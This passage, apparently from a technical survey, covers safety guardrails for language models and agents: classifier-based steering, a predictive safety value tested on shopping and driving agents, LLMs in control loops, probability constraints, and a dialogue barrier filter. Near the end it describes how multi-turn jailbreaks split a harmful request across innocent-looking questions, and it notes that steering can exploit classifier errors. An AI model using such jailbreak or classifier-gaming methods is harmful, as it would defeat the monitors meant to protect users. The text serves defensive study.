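Steering also moves hidden states away from the classifier's training data, which came from uncorrected responses. Each correction follows the direction in which the score rises fastest. This might make the text safer, or it might exploit an error in the classifier and leave the meaning much the same. The score rises in both cases, so testing for safety requires judging the responses themselves, as Tran and colleagues did.

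Singh and colleagues give a bound for a related problem, in which engineers replace a non-smooth classifier with a smooth copy. If the two classifiers' scores never differ by more than 0.04, a margin of 0.1 on the copy guarantees a margin of 0.06 on the original. No such bound connects either score to a person's judgement of the text.

None of the three proofs covers whether the text stays coherent after many corrections. The best evidence on fluency comes from PID steering, which changes every token. Nguyen and colleagues used another language model, Mistral-7B, to measure the perplexity of the steered text. Steering raised perplexity from 6.68 to 7.02 for Gemma and from 5.68 to 6.08 for Llama, so the text remained about as predictable as before. But perplexity is a poor test for repetition, because a phrase the text has already repeated several times is easy to predict. Safety filters can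 create stable resting points in machines, and corrections might similarly keep returning a language model to the same phrase.

The MMLU and GSM8K scores for BarrierSteer do not settle the question either, because they come from harmless prompts, on which a good filter should seldom act. The corrections accumulate in responses to harmful requests, and the main tests check those responses only for harmful text, so an incoherent answer could count as a success. Tran and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

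## Guardrails around AI agents that act over many steps

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the model's outputs as actions, such as clicking a button, paying a bill or steering a vehicle. Engineers can attach a safety layer to these actions without access to the model's hidden states. The state is then something like a bank balance or a car's position, and each action is one time step. Harm may take several steps to appear, so a layer that checks only the immediate result of each action can allow every step that leads to harm.

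### A safety value that looks ahead

*From Refusal to Recovery*, published in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference, judges an action by what can still happen afterwards. The designer first chooses a failure margin ℓ(s), which is negative when the world is in a forbidden state s. For a car, it can be the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The safety value V is the smallest margin the agent will ever reach if it does its best to avoid failure from now on. It satisfies the recursion

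V(z) = max over a of Q(z, a), with

Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(s₊), average of V(z₊) }.

Here z is the agent's record of recent observations and actions, a is the next action, and the plus sign marks the next step. If V is negative, no sequence of actions prevents a failure. Both parts of the guardrail use Q: the monitor rejects any action whose Q is not positive, and the fallback policy takes the action with the highest Q.

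One of the paper's test cases shows why looking ahead matters. A shopping agent has a cart of seven items costing $469.89 and can remove five before checkout, when the total must be within a $50 budget. An unguarded agent first removed items costing $68.50 and $23.95. It could still have kept the items at $14.47 and $16.99, which total $31.46, so V was 18.54. It then removed the $14.47 item. The cheapest pair it could now keep cost $50.99, so V was −0.99 and failure was certain, with two removals still to go. The agent finished at $118.98. The cart was over budget after each of the first three removals, so a check of the current total could not have shown that the third made failure certain.

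Using an average in the recursion is a weakness when outcomes are uncertain. If an action is equally likely to lead to a value of 10 or −4, the average is 3, so the action may count as safe even though it leads to failure half the time. A recursion that used the worst case instead would reject the action.

### Training the guardrail

Computing V exactly would mean searching through every possible sequence of outputs, so the researchers train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to approximate Q. The model acts in a simulator, at first mostly at random, and training moves its estimate of Q(z, a) towards

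(1 − γ)ℓ(s₊) + γ min{ ℓ(s₊), max over a₊ of Q(z₊, a₊) },

with γ = 0.99. With γ = 1, repeated updates need not bring two different estimates closer together. A smaller γ ensures that they do, but it also gives distant failures less weight. Suppose the margin stays at 1 until a failure makes it −1. Failures 70 or more steps away then get a positive Q and count as safe. This hardly matters for a shopping task with five removals, but it could for an agent that works through hundreds of steps.

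The model's scores for possible next tokens serve directly as values of Q. Only the token that ends an output changes the world, so earlier tokens keep the current margin. *From Refusal to Recovery* explains that exploring all 128,256 tokens tends to produce gibberish, so training considers only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the original model's probability. Training took 66 hours for driving and 150 hours for shopping, each on a single graphics processor.

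The driving experiment uses a modified recursion that counts an action as safe only if the car can still reach its goal without failing. The fallback can therefore finish the drive, unlike the fallback in the earlier obstacle-course experiment.

### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving test, a car moves at constant speed past two obstacles. At each step, the guardrail reads a text description of the scene and chooses left, right or straight on. The table shows the results when each method controlled the car throughout.

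| Method | Reached the goal (%) | Failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of training, with exact positions | 85.2 | 13.2 |
| Predictive guardrail | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| Training on a language model's verdict on each action | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 68.2 |

The two GPT models were not trained on this task and are no longer current, so the comparison does not show how well newer models would drive.

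The monitor's errors are more worrying than the failure rate. It accepted 99% of the actions from which its fallback could recover, but also 44% of those from which the fallback failed. The learned safe set is therefore too large in places, and a safety filter with that fault cannot guarantee forward invariance.

The researchers then used the same guardrail, without retraining, on driving agents built from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It gave the highest success rate for all three. The guardrail transfers because Q depends on the environment and the proposed action, not on the agent's weights. Another monitor, trained to predict only whether the next action would cause a failure, had a lower failure rate because it stopped the simulation when it detected danger, an option a real car at speed does not have. When the researchers gave that monitor a fallback policy, success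 hardly improved because it often intervened too late to recover.

All three agents drove in the same simulated environment, so the test shows transfer between agents but not between environments. A different agent may also visit states where the learned Q is less accurate.

The shopping test had only eight starting carts. The guardrail kept seven of the eight within budget, as did GPT-4o, while the unguarded Llama models kept four or five.

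In the driver-assistance test, another language model played the driver and the guardrail could only give advice. Success rose from 44.9% to 64.2% with an ordinary driver, and from 26.4% to 41.6% with one that responded only to urgent warnings. The guardrail intervened at more than 60% of steps in both cases. The guardrail's prompt included the correct steering action, so this experiment tests how well it persuades a driver, not whether it can identify the safe action.

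If Q were exact and outcomes were predictable, the guardrail would keep any agent safe from any starting state where V is positive. But the trained network only approximates Q, and *From Refusal to Recovery* gives no formal guarantee for it. The method also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, and the safety rule is fixed during training.

### Language models inside physical control loops

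A language model that helps to run a machine can be the added component, with the machine and its existing controller as the base system. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys such designs and recommends using the language model as a slow supervisor. The model chooses settings, such as a target value, every few seconds or minutes, and a fast controller with its own stability proof handles the rest of the control.

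When a language model supplies a controller's settings, its faults can be treated as problems that control engineers already know. Irregular calls become irregular sampling, the time the model takes to answer becomes a delay, and a failed call becomes a lost message, after which the controller keeps its last setting. A plausible but wrong answer becomes a disturbance δ, so the model supplies θ* + δ instead of the ideal setting θ*. This error changes the controller's action by at most L|δ|, where L limits how strongly the action depends on the setting. Input-to-state stability then bounds the effect on the machine.

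In the room, suppose a constant disturbance acts and a language model chooses a constant correction to cancel it. If the correction is wrong by at most e, the input-to-state bound from the first section gives

|x(t)| ≤ 0.8ᵗ|x(0)| + 5e.

An error of 0.2 thus leaves the state within 1 of the target, apart from a remainder that fades over time. The timing of the calls matters only if the ideal correction changes. If it changes by at most v per step and the current setting is based on data up to n steps old, an error of e can grow to e + vn. With v = 0.01 and n = 30, the error can grow from 0.2 to 0.5, which raises the bound from 1 to 2.5.

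This argument covers a correction that the controller adds to its action. Du and Chan also list controller gains among the settings a language model might choose, and no fixed L exists for those. In the room example, an error of δ in the gain changes the action by δx, which grows with the state. If the ideal layer is u = −0.3x and the language model gets the sign wrong, the room's state diverges. A designer would have to restrict the model to gains known to be safe. With more than one state variable, the designer would also need a common Lyapunov function or a dwell time.

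### What could justify a bound on the error

The safest justification is a cap that a program enforces, as with the capped layer in the first section. If the cap is 0.2 in either direction and the ideal correction is within that range, the error cannot exceed 0.4. The state therefore ends up within 2 of the target, whatever the language model writes.

A tighter bound requires evidence about the model. Testing can support a statement such as "at most 1% of calls have an error above 0.2", but only for inputs like those tested. Du and Chan therefore assume a bound in probability and allow for rare, very large errors. Under the weaker assumption that the average size of the error is at most m at every step, the average distance from the target ends up within 5m, although individual deviations can be much larger.

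Errors may also become more common as the machine moves into unfamiliar conditions. They then depend on the state, which creates feedback again. Suppose |δ| ≤ 0.2 + b|x|. The eventual bound on the state is then 0.2/(0.2 − b), which is 1 when b = 0 and 2 when b = 0.1. There is no bound once b reaches 0.2, so knowing that errors are small in normal operation is not enough to guarantee that the state stays bounded.

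Many agent tasks also have no single ideal output against which to measure error. Du and Chan call their stability result "a design template, not a theorem". They report that related surveys consistently lack a bound on the language model's error and a stability proof based on one.

### Constraints with a stated probability

Instead of bounding the size of an error, a designer can limit how often an action breaks a rule. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, place an AI model inside an optimisation problem that chooses the action u with the lowest cost, subject to

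Pr(c(u; s) < 0) ≤ r.

Here c is negative when the action breaks the rule in the true situation s, and r is a limit set by the user. A second model, the safety classifier, estimates whether the action is safe. Examples with known safety labels show how far to trust that estimate.

For example, let r be 1%, and suppose the user states that 10% of a chatbot's candidate responses are harmful. In the labelled examples, the classifier passes 95% of the harmless responses and 5% of the harmful ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a response it passes is harmful is

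0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.6%,

so the system may use it. If attackers raise the share of harmful candidates to 30%, the true figure becomes 2.2%, but the system still calculates 0.6% from the share that the user stated.

Because the classifier was trained on the same labelled examples, its accuracy on them may be misleadingly high. Kim and colleagues correct for this by considering every output within a distance ξ of the classifier's actual output on each example. An example counts towards the upper limit on how often the classifier gives a label if any of those outputs would give that label, and towards the lower limit only if all of them would. They prove that the true rate lies between these limits if ξ is large enough and the inputs meet certain conditions. How large ξ must be depends on the classifier's Lipschitz constant and on how well the examples cover the inputs,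 both of which are hard to establish for a large language model.

At similar performance, the reported violation rates are up to 28 times lower than those of earlier methods in production planning, 140 times lower in reinforcement learning and 3 times lower in language generation.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) reserves a separate dataset for a final safety test. If the algorithm cannot show with high confidence that the trained model meets the safety limit, it returns "No Solution Found", and the user may go back to the original model.

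An agent can stay within a risk limit on each action and still be likely to break a rule over a whole task. If each of 100 actions has an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation is 63%. Limiting each action to 0.01% would keep the total to at most 1% even without independence, but checking such a low rate takes far more labelled examples. The agent's actions also affect its data, so the data are not independent draws. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) treats such data as a separate case. Its proposed guardrail weighs several theories of what counts as harm by how well they explain the data, and blocks an action that is too likely to be harmful.

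### Barriers over a conversation

In a multi-turn jailbreak, an attacker spreads a harmful request over several questions that look innocent one at a time. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) treats each turn as a time step. One network keeps a state xₖ that summarises the conversation and updates it with each question. A second network computes h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ), the predicted probability that question uₖ will produce an unsafe answer minus the probability of the most likely safe rating. A negative h means safe, the opposite of the usual sign for a barrier function. The barrier for a state is the largest h over every question the user might reasonably ask next, plus a margin.

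Hu and colleagues prove that the conversation stays safe if the barrier is negative now and remains negative after every possible next question. Because no program can list all those questions, they train on the assumption that the attacks in their data already contain the worst question at each turn. The proof also assumes that the learned networks predict the conversation correctly.

In use, the filter scores each question before the language model sees it and blocks those it predicts to be unsafe. In one published example, an attacker asks about heist films and then requests a plan for a robbery. The fifth question scored −0.2174 and the sixth scored 0.0002, which the filter blocked. The state after the fifth turn did not satisfy the theorem's condition, because an unsafe question was available. Keeping the conversation safe depended on the filter scoring that question correctly, which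 it did by a very small margin.

On GPT-4o, the filter reduced the success rate of three kinds of attack from 60% to 3.5%, from 56.5% to 26% and from 72.5% to 32.5%. A helpfulness score fell from 9.35 to 8.77 out of 10, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.4% to 2.6%. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested the filter on Llama-3.1-8B with seven kinds of attack in *TRACE*, while evaluating their own rival defence. The filter reduced average attack success from 74.9% to 50.6%, with large reductions for some attacks and very small ones for others. This suggests that the attacks used in training do not represent the worst questions in general.

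### What each method assumes about the environment

| Method | What engineers need | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive guardrail | A simulator that reports failures reliably | The exact safety value, not the trained network |
| Bounded disturbance | A physical loop that is input-to-state stable, and a bound on the language model's error | The machine's distance from its target |
| Probability constraint | Labelled examples that cover the inputs, and the share of unsafe cases | The violation rate for one action at a time |
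| Dialogue barrier | The questions a user might ask next | The learned model of the conversation |

A change in the environment can undermine any of these. Suppose the online shop starts adding a $10 delivery fee at checkout. The predictive guardrail's final cart in the seven-item example, which cost $40.94, would now cost $50.94. A guardrail trained without the fee would still accept that cart, and a classifier tested on old labels would still label it safe. If an engineer had treated unknown charges as a disturbance of up to $10 and lowered the budget to $40, the guardrail would have rejected the cart. The adaptive threshold from the section on safety filters could also respond, but only after the agent had overspent.
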